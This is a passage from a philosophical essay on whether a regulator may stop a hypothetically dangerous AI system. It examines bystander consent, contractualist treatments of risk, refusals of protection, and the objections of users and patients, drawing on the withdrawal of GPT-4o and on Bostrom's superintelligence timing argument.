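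If anything, the ruling moves legal responsibility towards users. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose users to criminal liability, a worry that would make no sense if a user's permission made the access lawful. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users. A developer that wanted to apply the ruling to catastrophic risk would have to say that its 50 million customers were the ones endangering bystanders, and those customers would then need a justification of their own.

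As McCarthy reports, the judges did not rule on whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the branch of law under which an injured bystander would normally sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the result could differ for agents with greater autonomy, or if the AI company's servers communicated directly with the website. A developer that runs a dangerous system in its own data centre is in a very different position from a company whose software runs on a customer's laptop, particularly if no customer asked for whatever causes the accident.

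The users' interests did influence the court. MediaPost quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice." Consumer choice is a reason to be slow to stop a useful product, but it has to be weighed against harm to other people. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Part of it was that the assistant might not choose the best product or price, which gives far less reason to override users' choice than a million deaths would.

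Amazon has since turned to contract law. In September it blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and showed Muse's users a message that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed." Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity at about the same time. Amazon is relying on its customers' consent to terms of service, which may be no better informed than the consent an AI company would rely on. But unlike a bystander, who has no way to keep out an AI accident, Amazon can block an agent from its store even if its argument about consent fails.

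### Between asking everyone and asking no one

Even if users cannot accept the risk on behalf of bystanders, the company cannot ask every bystander for consent. Nozick's train company faces the same problem, and a similar rule for drivers would make it impossible for anyone to drive. But if nobody's consent mattered, people could risk strangers' lives whenever they thought the odds were favorable.

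The size of a risk does not determine whether users can accept it for others either. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so a person's average chance of dying in one this year is about 1 in 6,700. That is 12,000 times the chance of dying in the AI accident, so any limit on risk high enough to allow driving would also allow the AI system. Nozick proposed compensation, but other philosophers have tried to explain when a risk is fair to the person who bears it.

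The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override a person's right only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because drivers endanger one another and all benefit from being able to drive. In later work, Hansson also requires that the person use the advantages and have as much influence over the risk as everyone in her position can have without losing the benefits.

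Hansson therefore gives some moral weight to a bystander's own use of the system, but none to other people's use. The translator gets something in return for her risk, whereas the farmer bears risk without getting the service. The company might reply that he benefits indirectly, for instance from medicines that scientists developed with AI. Hansson's account is weakest here, because it is unclear how much the system of exchange should include. If it includes only this product, it is unfair to the farmer, but if it includes the whole economy, almost any company could claim that everyone benefits somehow.

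Another approach is to ask what bystanders would agree to if they were rational and well informed. The farmer's expected loss is only 12.5 cents a year, so if cheaper food or better medicine brought him a dollar's worth of benefit, a self-interested person in his place would accept the risk. This is called hypothetical consent. The standard objection, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made in the 1970s, is that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all." Hypothetical consent may be enough for an unconscious patient, whom nobody can ask, but the farmer can be asked, and he says no. If the company goes ahead because a rational person would have said yes, it may be right that the risk is reasonable, but the farmer still has not consented to it.

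### Each person's complaint, before and after

Contractualists, who judge conduct by whether it can be justified to each person, do not require consent. As Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is right if it can be justified to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Contractualists usually compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so a thousand mild headaches cannot outweigh one death. They disagree about risk because a person's complaint looks very different before and after the event.

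One version of contractualism measures complaints beforehand (*ex ante*). Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines it as the view that we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, where the strength of each claim depends on the policy's expected value to that person. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends this version with the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection but otherwise fail, so about 1,000 would die. Frick favours the second because it gives every child better prospects, and a parent thinking only of his own child would probably choose it too.

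The other version measures complaints by how things turn out (*ex post*). A dead child's complaint is much stronger than that of a child with a limp, so this version favours the first vaccine. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon likewise argued that a person's complaint is no weaker because the harm was unlikely. He thought a low probability affects how much care people must take, not how bad the harm is for its victim.

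To apply both versions to the AI system, suppose that 20,000 hospital patients depend on it. A stop would be expected to cause 2 deaths among them, so each patient's chance of dying from the stop would be 1 in 10,000.

| When complaints are measured | Bystander's complaint if the system runs | Patient's complaint if it stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | A 1 in 80 million chance of death | A 1 in 10,000 chance of death | Keep running |
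| After the event, ignoring probability | Death | Death | A tie, so numbers decide: stop |

On the first test, the patient's claim is 8,000 times as strong as the bystander's, so the company may keep the system running even though that means 100 expected deaths instead of 2. On the second test, the complaints are equally strong, and Scanlon allows the number of people to break a tie, which clearly favors the bystanders.

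The second result depends on giving a death full weight however unlikely it is. Some contractualists give a complaint full weight only if somebody is sure to suffer the harm. If they discount other complaints by the chance that anybody will suffer the harm, the bystander's complaint gets a weight of 1 in 10,000, and the patient's gets about 86 per cent, the chance that at least one patient dies if the deaths are independent. The comparison then favours the company again. Comparing people one at a time seems a poor way to deal with an unlikely disaster that would kill many of them at once.

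Ignoring probability has drawbacks too. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, points out that if people may object based on actual outcomes, the risks of most public policy become hard to justify. Air travel would have to end, because a person killed by a falling aeroplane loses far more than any passenger would lose by staying at home. Scanlon's emphasis on care avoids this result, because an airline may fly if it maintains its planes properly. The AI company would have to meet the same standard. Engineers can repair its system, so running it before the repair is like flying with a known engine fault.

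The legal philosopher John Oberdiek explains in *Imposing Risk* (2017) why a bystander might have a complaint even if the accident never happens. Imposing a risk on someone takes away safe options, much as setting a trap on a path leaves her fewer safe ways to walk even if she never steps in it. This argument fits the farmer unusually well, because an accident that could strike anywhere leaves him no safe place to go. But every car on the road also makes some options less safe, so Oberdiek still needs a way to say which risks are serious enough to forbid. At odds of 1 in 80 million, the farmer has lost very little safety.

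Judging complaints beforehand also makes it harder to explain what the company would owe its victims. The system might have been justifiable to the farmer because his risk was so small, and that would still be true after it killed his daughter. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* mainly argues, more generally, that the *ex ante* version cannot explain why victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. Suikkanen proposes a compromise in which people may object both to the harms that occur and to the risks they have to live under.

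The *ex ante* result can also change with information about who would die. Suppose engineers discover that the accident, if it happens, will kill the million residents of one particular city. The expected death toll is still 100, but each resident's chance of dying is now 1 in 10,000, the same as a patient's. The residents' claims now equal the patients', and if ties go to the larger group, the system must stop. Suikkanen objects that *ex ante* views make irrelevant information about identity morally important in this way. A company that relied on such a view would have a reason not to find out whom its system was most likely to kill.

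## Protecting people who refuse protection

Users cannot accept the risk of an accident on behalf of bystanders, but some people may not want to be protected from it. Suppose the translator, who has already told the company that she accepts her own share of the danger, writes to ask the regulator not to stop the system on her account. Millions of other enthusiasts send the same letter. The regulator has to decide whether the letters weaken its moral right to act.

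People who refuse protection might be able to block an intervention, because the consent requirement forbids defending people who validly refuse. *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* rejects a stricter version, which requires people to have agreed to the defence, because it would forbid a passer-by from stopping a murderer who is about to stab a sleeping man. The difference matters a great deal when an AI system endangers everyone, because few of the world's 8 billion people will have heard of the system, and a regulator that needed their agreement could never act. Under the weaker version, the regulator has to consider only the people who wrote to refuse. According to *Necessity and Other-Defence*, a rescuer's permission depends on the victim's right not to suffer the harm. A sleeping man has that right as much as anyone, which supports the weaker version.

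Some of the letters would not be valid refusals. A user who believes an advertisement that the system is perfectly safe is not informed, and an employee whose manager hands out letters to sign may not be refusing freely. Parry's *Intervention and Consent* (2025) discusses a harder case, in which North Koreans turn down foreign help because they think the ruling family has a divine right to rule them. It seems implausible that their refusal could make a rescue wrong, but it is disrespectful to tell oppressed people that they are not competent to decide about their own lives. A regulator would face a milder version of this problem if it dismissed every enthusiast as a victim of marketing. It could reasonably disregard refusals from people who had never seen the estimate of 1 in 10,000, but it should accept the refusal of someone who has read and understood it.

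Sometimes people count as refusing rescue even when they are silent. Doctors should not give a transfusion to an unconscious patient who has a refusal tattooed on his body. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose argument Parry reports, adds that they should also hold back if they know the patient's convictions well enough to predict that he would refuse. On this view, an intervener planning to bomb a data centre should treat a village of strict pacifists as refusing, even if no villager has heard of the plan.

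### Why one victim's refusal could matter

The simplest example supporting the requirement is the pacifist in the lift, which Parry calls Elevator 1. An enemy is sawing through the cable, and a passer-by could shoot him. Many philosophers think the passer-by must not shoot once the pacifist refuses help. This is puzzling at first, because the enemy has forfeited his claim not to be shot and so cannot complain.

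Parry's explanation is that the enemy's loss of his claim removes an objection to shooting him but gives no reason to do it. Even a murderer's life matters, so a victim who can easily run away should do that instead of killing him. Normally the reason for shooting is that it saves the victim. But Parry argues that people control whether others may use their good to justify an act, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. Just as you may not borrow my car without my permission, you may not justify killing someone by citing a benefit to me that I have refused. He calls this the Power of Prudential Exclusion. Once the man in the lift has used it, the passer-by can no longer cite his survival as a reason to shoot, and her other reasons are too weak to justify a killing.

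The philosopher Seth Lazar disagrees. He argues that a person's life is valuable from everyone's point of view, which gives everyone a reason to protect it. On his view, the man in the lift cannot remove that value by refusing help, so the passer-by may still shoot.

Parry replies that the man's life can keep its value even if his refusal defeats the reasons for saving it, just as a party can still be fun even if a promise to stay at home defeats the reasons for going. Parry also argues that Lazar confuses who has a reason with what can override it. Everyone may have a reason to preserve a great painting, but its owner still has the right to decide what happens to it.

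The most important reply is a case called Patient. A sick man will die without a blood transfusion, which a doctor could give him easily and safely, but he refuses it on religious grounds. It would clearly be wrong to give it to him anyway. His life is as valuable as the life of the man in the lift, so if that value were enough to override a refusal, the doctor would be allowed to give him the transfusion. She would have a better case than the passer-by, because she would not have to kill anyone.

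The doctor would have to put a needle into the patient's arm, whereas the passer-by never touches the man in the lift. Parry answers that it would be odd if she were free to shoot but had to stop if the rescue also involved scratching the man's arm. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks that bodily contact alone distinguishes the cases. Others will say that the lift case involves a murder and the hospital case only an illness, and that a rescuer has a reason to prevent murder whether or not the victim wants to benefit.

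Parry tests this with two falling rocks. The wind has blown one off a cliff, and it will kill one person and break another's leg. A villain has pushed the other, which will kill one person. Betty can destroy only one rock, and it seems clear that she should destroy the first, even though this allows a murder. Each rock would kill one person, so the injustice of the murder seems to matter less than a broken leg. Preventing that injustice can therefore hardly be enough to justify killing someone. Parry allows that it might justify a much milder harm, such as spraining the attacker's wrist, even if the victim refuses help.

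This exception could cover many ways of stopping an AI system. If the company was wronging bystanders, and a two-week suspension would cost it some revenue and hurt nobody else, the regulator could perhaps justify the suspension by that wrong alone, whatever the letters said. But in the invented case, the stop would also cause 2 expected deaths among hospital patients, so the regulator needs a much stronger justification.

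### When a group disagrees

A global AI system endangers its enthusiasts and their neighbours together, and nobody can stop it for only some of them. Parry's Elevator 2 case raises the same problem. Five people are in a lift. Four refuse rescue because they are committed to non-violence, and the fifth wants it. A passer-by can save all of them or none. Most people who consider the case think she may shoot to save them.

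If that is right, rescuers do not need the consent of the majority. Parry based the case on an example from Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman, who doubt that a group has "normative dominion over its members" when their basic rights are at stake. *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent* (Bowen 2021) recounts another of their examples, in which the American Confederacy has won its independence and kept slavery. If majority consent were necessary, the North could invade to end slavery only if most of the slaves welcomed the invasion. Altman and Wellman find this implausible, and it is hard to see why a slave who wants freedom should need most of the others to agree.

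Altman and Wellman, Jeff McMahan and Helen Frowe conclude that consent has very little bearing on whether outsiders may protect a group of people. Under the rule of minimal consent, a rescuer may defend a whole group if at least one member has not validly refused. Any large group includes infants, who cannot refuse, so this rule would almost never prevent a rescue. Frowe therefore recommends dropping consent as a separate condition for humanitarian intervention, the use of armed force to protect people in another country. Refusals could still be useful as evidence. If most people in a war zone oppose an invasion, they may know something the invaders do not, and the invasion is more likely to fail without their cooperation. But an intervener who already knew all the relevant facts could ignore the refusals.

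Parry agrees that one victim willing to be defended is enough in Elevator 2, but only because saving one person is enough to justify killing one murderer. He then changes the case so that the passer-by has only a grenade, which will also kill an innocent bystander. She may not kill one innocent person to save one other, so she must save more people, and Parry assumes for illustration that she must save five. If four of the five people in the lift refuse protection, she can count only one life, so she may not throw the grenade.

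His general rule is that the people who have not refused the defence must gain enough from it to justify all the harm it does. Benefits to people who refuse cannot help justify harming innocent people. The three rules give different results depending on how many people refuse and how much harm the defence does.

| Case | Majority consent | Minimal consent | Parry's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One victim, who refuses | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
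| Four of five victims refuse; only the attacker dies | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Four of five victims refuse; a bystander also dies | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| One of five victims refuses; a bystander also dies | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

A rescue can also be easier to justify when the people it endangers accept the risk. In a later variation, Parry imagines that the bystander knows the grenade may injure him and is willing to take that chance for the sake of the five. The rescuer can then give less weight to the risk to him.

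### How one refusal can tip a case

In the last row of the table, four people want rescue, but the fifth, whom Parry calls Rafi, refuses because he is a pacifist, and all five die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that if a majority should not have a veto over the rescue of a minority, it seems even worse to give one person a veto over the rescue of four.

One objection to Parry is that Rafi owes the others help. People ought to carry out easy rescues, and someone who refuses to lend a rope to save four drowning swimmers has little ground for complaint if a stranger takes it. If Rafi similarly has a duty to let his own survival count in favour of throwing the grenade, his refusal is invalid and the passer-by may throw it.

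Parry replies that nobody has a reason to create a justification for killing an innocent person. He imagines a trolley rolling towards four people tied to a track. Someone could divert it onto a side track, but it would kill a person there, and saving four lives is not enough to justify that. Barry is crossing the main track further down on his way to work. If he stays there, the trolley threatens five people, and diverting it becomes permissible. Parry thinks that Barry has no reason to stay, and that it would be absurd for him to step back onto the track once he had crossed. Weighing the four against the person on the side track already gives the four people's claims full weight, and they are insufficient. Using those claims again as a reason for Barry to put himself in danger too would count them twice.

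This is convincing about Barry, who can walk away unhurt, but Rafi's position is slightly different because he stays in the lift and dies with the others. The passer-by could prevent five deaths, and Rafi's refusal affects only whether she may count his life in justifying the killing. The dispute therefore depends on whether people have the power over their own good that Parry describes. Someone who doubts it will think that four people die because of a technicality, but someone who accepts it can answer that the four are no worse off than if Rafi had not been in the lift, since four lives would not have justified killing the bystander then either. Rafi would not have a veto if there were six people in the lift, because the other five would be enough to justify throwing the grenade.

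### Bowen's rival account

Bowen agrees that people can refuse to let their own good count towards justifying a rescue, but thinks that by refusing they also keep their right not to be exposed to its risks. Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of paralysing a woman from the waist down. A rescuer can shoot him, but with a 5 per cent chance that the woman will lose the use of an arm. The rescue is in her interest, and if she were unconscious, the rescuer could presume that she would agree. If she refuses, however, she keeps her right not to be exposed to the 5 per cent risk.

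Someone could accept only this part of the account and require consent only when a rescue endangers the person it is meant to help. Bowen prefers to require consent even in cases like Elevator 1, where the shot does not endanger the victim.

In one of Bowen's group cases, an attacker threatens to paralyse five people, and shooting him gives each of them a 10 per cent chance of death. Three of them refuse to be defended. The rescuer may not justify shooting by the benefit to those three, and she must also count the danger to them as a reason against shooting. If that danger were trivial, she could still shoot for the sake of the other two. Bowen assumes that a 10 per cent chance of killing each of the three is too high for her to do so.

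Bowen therefore criticises Parry's proposed test of whether the rescue would be permissible if the people who refused it did not exist, because they do exist and the rescue might kill them. For the same reason, Bowen thinks pilots in a humanitarian war should take as much care over a region that has refused the war as they would over a neutral country. They should fly lower there to bomb more accurately, even though this exposes them to more anti-aircraft fire.

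People might then refuse just to get the extra care, while relying on their neighbours' consent for the rescue to go ahead. Bowen thinks that such people act wrongly but that their refusals still count, because consent given for a bad reason normally counts too. If I promise my partner not to let anyone else touch me and then let someone touch me, I wrong my partner, but the other person has my permission. An enthusiast who refused to let outsiders stop the system only because she owned shares in the company could use the same argument.

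### How many refusals would block the stop

Applying Parry's rule to the invented case requires two assumptions that do not come from Parry. The first is that a stop must prevent at least 20 deaths for each death it causes. The second is that the calculation can use expected deaths, although Parry's lift cases leave no doubt about who will die. The stop causes 2 expected deaths among hospital patients, so it must prevent at least 40. At present it prevents 100, so it meets this ratio. The calculation counts ending a service that patients depend on as harming them, which some philosophers would dispute.

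If the accident is equally likely to kill anyone, each 1 per cent of the people at risk accounts for 1 of the 100 expected deaths. Let r be the share of them who validly refuse protection. The regulator can then count 100 × (1 − r) deaths prevented, and the stop remains permissible as long as

100 × (1 − r) ≥ 40, which means r ≤ 0.6.

Refusals therefore block the stop once more than 60 per cent of the people at risk, or 4.8 billion people, refuse. If all 50 million users refused, that would remove only 0.625 of a death from the calculation. Even a billion users refusing would remove only 12.5 deaths, leaving more than twice as many as the regulator needs to justify the stop.

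Adults' refusals are less likely to block the stop when children are also at risk. About 30 per cent of the world's people are under 18. Suppose that none of them can validly refuse, which is a simplification because many 17-year-olds are competent. They account for 30 of the 100 expected deaths, and the regulator can count those whatever the adults say. It needs only 10 more to justify the stop, so the adults could block it only if more than 60 of the remaining 70 deaths were among people who refused, which is about 86 per cent of all adults. If children and others who cannot refuse made up at least 40 per cent of the people at risk, refusals could not block the stop.

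The assumed ratio makes a large difference to these results.

| Deaths a stop must prevent for each it causes | Total it must prevent | Refusals that block it if everyone can refuse | Refusals that block it if 30 per cent are children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | More than 90 per cent of people | No number is enough |
| 20 | 40 | More than 60 per cent of people | More than 86 per cent of adults |
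| 40 | 80 | More than 20 per cent of people | More than 29 per cent of adults |
| 50 | 100 | Any refusal | Any adult's refusal |

A more violent stop could also be so narrowly justified that a single refusal would make it impermissible. Suppose a state bombs the data centre and kills three night guards as well as the two patients. At 20 to 1, the attack must prevent 100 deaths, and it prevents exactly 100. The farmer, who does not want anyone to bomb a data centre to protect him, could then make the attack impermissible by himself, even though his refusal removes only one 80-millionth of a death from the calculation. No real estimate is that precise, so nobody could know that his refusal had made the difference. But if an attack is justified only when almost everyone's benefit counts, even a small pacifist minority gives the attacker a good reason to hold back. The same people may not object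 to a regulator's order, so an intervener has to ask which kinds of intervention they refuse.

Willing patients would have the opposite effect. If half of the 20,000 patients validly agreed to bear the risk of the stop, and their deaths therefore no longer counted in the calculation, only 1 expected death from the stop would still count. The stop would then have to prevent 20 deaths, and refusals would block it only if they exceeded 80 per cent.

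Bowen's account gives a different result if the stop endangers the same people it protects. Suppose that the 2 deaths would come from power cuts that could kill anyone in the world, and that half the world refuses protection. If the people who refused did not exist, the stop would prevent 50 deaths and cause 1, which is the same ratio as before. On that test, refusals could never block the stop as long as anybody had not refused. Bowen instead counts the danger to those who refuse as a cost, while those who consent waive their objection to it. If everyone who does not refuse consents, the stop must satisfy

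100 × (1 − r) ≥ 20 × 2r,

and refusals block it above about 71 per cent.

Using expected deaths also hides how many people who never refused protection would die in an accident. Suppose that 61 per cent of people refuse, the regulator leaves the system running, and the accident kills a million people. About 390,000 of them never refused. Someone who judges complaints by how things turn out, as Scanlon does, could fairly ask whether 2 expected deaths among patients were a good enough reason to leave those people in danger.

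### Refusing for oneself and for a neighbour

The translator can decline protection only in a limited sense. She can have the regulator disregard her own 1 in 80 million risk of death when it decides whether to stop the system, but it cannot stop the system for everyone else and leave it running for her.

Parry describes two hospital cases that resemble her situation. In the first, Bob will die without a medicinal gas, but he refuses it on religious grounds. A doctor who pumps it into his room anyway wrongs him. In the second, Bob has only a slipped disc, but Dave, in the next bed, will develop a lifelong debilitating condition unless he gets the gas at once. Dave wants it, but the doctor can treat him only by filling the whole ward, so Bob will breathe it too. Parry thinks this may well be permissible, even though it prevents only a disability and the first treatment prevented a death. The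 doctor is acting for Dave's sake, and Dave has not refused.

A regulator that stops the system to protect the farmer and everyone else who has not refused protection is like the second doctor. The translator receives protection she did not want, but the regulator did not use her welfare to justify the stop, so she cannot complain that it overruled her for her own good. She can still object to losing a tool she relies on, but that is a different objection and needs a separate answer.

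The translator has no similar power to refuse protection for the farmer. On Parry's account, people can refuse a benefit because they have authority over their own good, and the farmer's survival is part of his good, not hers. Even if fifty million users refuse their own benefits, the farmer's still counts in full, unless a vote could somehow give a majority authority over it. The translator could refuse in the farmer's name if he had authorised her to answer for him, but he has not.

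In a close case, the farmer might still lose his protection because of her refusal, as happened with Rafi's. Her refusal would remove one of the reasons for a stop that was only just justified, but the regulator would still have to consider the farmer. With 100 expected deaths against 2, this case is not close, so her letter has almost no effect on his protection.

Her children are the hardest case among her neighbours, because parents make many decisions for their children, including medical ones. But courts in Britain and the United States regularly authorise blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a child labour case, the US Supreme Court said that parents may become martyrs themselves but are not free to "make martyrs of their children". If parents could refuse for their children, and did so as often as adults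 refused for themselves, the share of adults needed to block the stop would fall from 86 per cent back to 60.

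## Objections from those who lose by a stop

The translator cannot keep the system running by refusing protection, but she can object that a stop takes away a tool she uses every day. The strength of this objection depends on what she has lost. For comparison, a man who drinks coffee in the same café every morning has an interest in the café because he is better off while it stays open. If he has paid for ten coffees in advance, he also has a right to them. If the owner promised to stay for five years and he rented the office next door because of that, he has relied on the promise, and the owner owes him some consideration before closing.

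### What GPT-4o's users lost

Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, made all of these complaints when the company withdrew its GPT-4o model. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, people protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, since only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

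In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 13 per cent described dependence on the model for work or similar tasks, and 27 per cent described an attachment to it. One user had named the model Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Among posts that called the change "forced" or "imposed", 52 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. But the first group had only 31 posts, and the whole sample came from 381 accounts.

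For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the movement until March 2026 and used a language model to sort 61,846 posts. Of these, 27,560 contained a definite demand. The demand was for access to GPT-4o in 42 per cent of them, for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46 per cent, for a fairer transition in about 12 per cent, and for compensation or some other remedy in only 1 per cent. The figures are rough, because Wu has so far checked the reliability of only part of the sorting.

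The protests over GPT-4o are good evidence that some users relied on the model and had a strong interest in it, but they don't establish a right to it. Such a right would give OpenAI a duty to keep running the model, and a monthly subscription to a chatbot is hardly a promise to run one model forever. The right would also have strange consequences. If each of the 50 million users in the hypothetical case had a right to the system, the company could not switch it off for repairs until all of them agreed.

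Users can have a complaint when an outsider such as a regulator stops a system, even if the company could have withdrawn it at any time for any reason. A shopkeeper may turn a customer away, but if a gang bars the door, the customer has a complaint of her own, because the gang interferes with her freedom to deal with someone who is willing to serve her.

OpenAI left users who lost GPT-4o free to find substitutes. Some built their own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*), and software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. A government that bans a dangerous capability may close off the substitutes too. Even a narrower order can end dealings that both a company and its customers want to continue, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

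Customers are free to buy from a willing supplier only what the supplier has a right to sell. A customer has no complaint if the police bar the door of a shop that sells stolen bicycles. So if the company wrongs bystanders by running the system, the translator can ask for her files and a refund for the unused part of her subscription, but she cannot demand the service. If the company wrongs nobody, her complaint adds to the company's. Whether an ordinary user's objection succeeds therefore depends largely on whether the developer's does.

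Reliance, by contrast, supports an objection mainly against whoever encouraged it. Altman's promise gave GPT-4o's users a reason to expect more than the fifteen days' notice they got, but it did not bind anyone outside OpenAI. An intervener could create a similar expectation. In 1999, the English Court of Appeal held that a health authority could not close a home for severely disabled people after promising Pamela Coughlan and other residents that they could live there for life. Likewise, a health ministry that had urged hospitals to adopt an AI system would owe their patients more than a regulator would if it had never recommended the system.

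### Ceasing to help and blocking help

The hospital patients have a much stronger objection than the translator does, because a stop is expected to kill two of them. An intervener might reply that the stop would not kill anyone, because the patients would die of their illnesses and the machine would only have stopped helping them.

In a 1993 article on withdrawing aid, McMahan describes a man who jumps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a net under him and runs off to help others, and the man's enemy then pulls the net away. The enemy has killed him, although he only removed help. In another version, the firefighter sees two more people jumping and moves the net to catch them instead. McMahan thinks the firefighter lets the first man die. The cases differ in whose help is removed. People who withdraw help they are still giving put the recipient back in the danger he was already in,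 but people who remove someone else's help make him worse off than he would have been without them.

If the company switches off its own system, it resembles the firefighter, though it may break promises to the hospitals. A saboteur resembles the enemy. So does a regulator that orders the company to stop, even though its motives are better and the company's own engineers press the button, because the company would otherwise have gone on helping. A chipmaker or cloud provider that refuses to renew a contract is in an easier position, because it withdraws its own contribution to the patients' care and blocks nobody else's.

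A better reply for interveners is that this help endangers other people. Suppose a power station keeps a patient's ventilator going and its fumes kill people in the next town. An inspector who closes it blocks help that the patient needs, but the patient never had a right to have strangers breathe the fumes for his sake. The patient can answer that strangers must sometimes bear a little risk for him, as other drivers do when an ambulance goes through a red light. That is true, but a town would not tolerate ambulances that killed 50 strangers for every patient they saved, which is the ratio in the invented case.

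The classification does not change the result there, because the stop passes even if it must prevent 20 deaths for each one it causes. It would matter if the system were safer. If the chance of the accident were 1 in 250,000, the stop would prevent 4 expected deaths. That is enough if the two patients merely go without help, but not if the intervener kills them, because the stop would then have to prevent 40. The two views give different results whenever the chance lies between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 25,000.

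### Exemptions, notice and compensation

The patients' objection also affects how an intervener should carry out a permissible stop. It could exempt the hospitals, which we can suppose account for 1 per cent of the system's use. If the danger rises in proportion to use, leaving the system on for them alone causes 1 expected death and saves 2 patients, so the exemption is worth having. If the danger barely depends on use, because a single running copy could cause the accident, the exemption leaves nearly all of the 100 expected deaths in place and defeats the purpose of the stop.

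Giving notice before a stop can achieve the same result with less loss. Suppose the hospitals need 30 days to arrange a replacement, which would save both patients. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, waiting those 30 days would lead to about 8 expected deaths. A regulator that counts every death equally should therefore stop the system at once. But if the regulator may cause 2 deaths only to prevent 40, it has to wait, because stopping a month earlier would prevent only 8. This is true even though the stop as a whole is easy to justify. Anyone who finds this too cautious has a reason to doubt the ratio, or to think that the patients' claim is weaker because the system that helps them endangers others.

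If patients die despite these measures, their families have a good case for compensation, because the patients died for other people's safety. It may be impossible to tell which deaths the stop caused, so a fund for all the affected patients would be more practical than individual claims. The company that made hospitals depend on a dangerous system is the obvious first contributor, followed by the public that the stop protects. The translator's case is as weak as that of Nozick's factory owner, because losing the system leaves her no worse off than translators who never had it.

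### The lives that AI might save later

The patients' objection also applies on a far larger scale. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently advanced AI might save most of them, so any delay could lead to deaths on a scale that few accidents would match. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about the dangers of AI, works through this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

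The simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance that it goes badly, launching now lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97 per cent.

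The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Developers could launch the AI later, so Bostrom also calculates how long it is worth waiting while researchers reduce the risk. During the wait, people die whom the AI could have saved.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk now 5 per cent | Risk now 20 per cent | Risk now 50 per cent |
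|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10 per cent | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50 per cent | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |

These figures give a year of life in the distant future the same value as a year now. If people discount later years by 3 per cent annually, the wait lengthens from 8 months to 2.6 years. In other versions of the model, the best course is often to reach a capable system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety when they have the real system to study. The argument therefore allows some stops, though Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

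*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people already alive, so it gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he is old enough to stand to gain personally from faster development. A critic on the forum LessWrong called the paper a technically correct calculation that assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the paper's standpoint as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

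The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient who chooses an operation risks only his own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, since the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry. An 80-year-old with cancer might sensibly accept a 50 per cent risk that a healthy 20-year-old would be foolish to take. But she cannot accept it on his behalf, and the company's users cannot accept a risk on behalf of the farmer.

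Adding up years of life doesn't show who gains and who loses them. Among 100 people with 40 years left each, killing 97 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years each would raise the total from 4,000 years to 4,200. Bostrom's gamble is fairer because everyone gets the same chance of the long life, but most people would still want to be asked.

The harm from delay is still real. Someone who holds up a rescuer on the way to an accident blocks help just as the enemy with the net does, and it is no excuse that the rescuer had not yet arrived. The objection is best understood as a very large interest of unknown size. It gives interveners a strong reason to stop only the dangerous system and to let it restart once it is safe. The stop in the invented case does both, and would delay medical progress only if research depended on that system.

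### Users who say that a ban silences them

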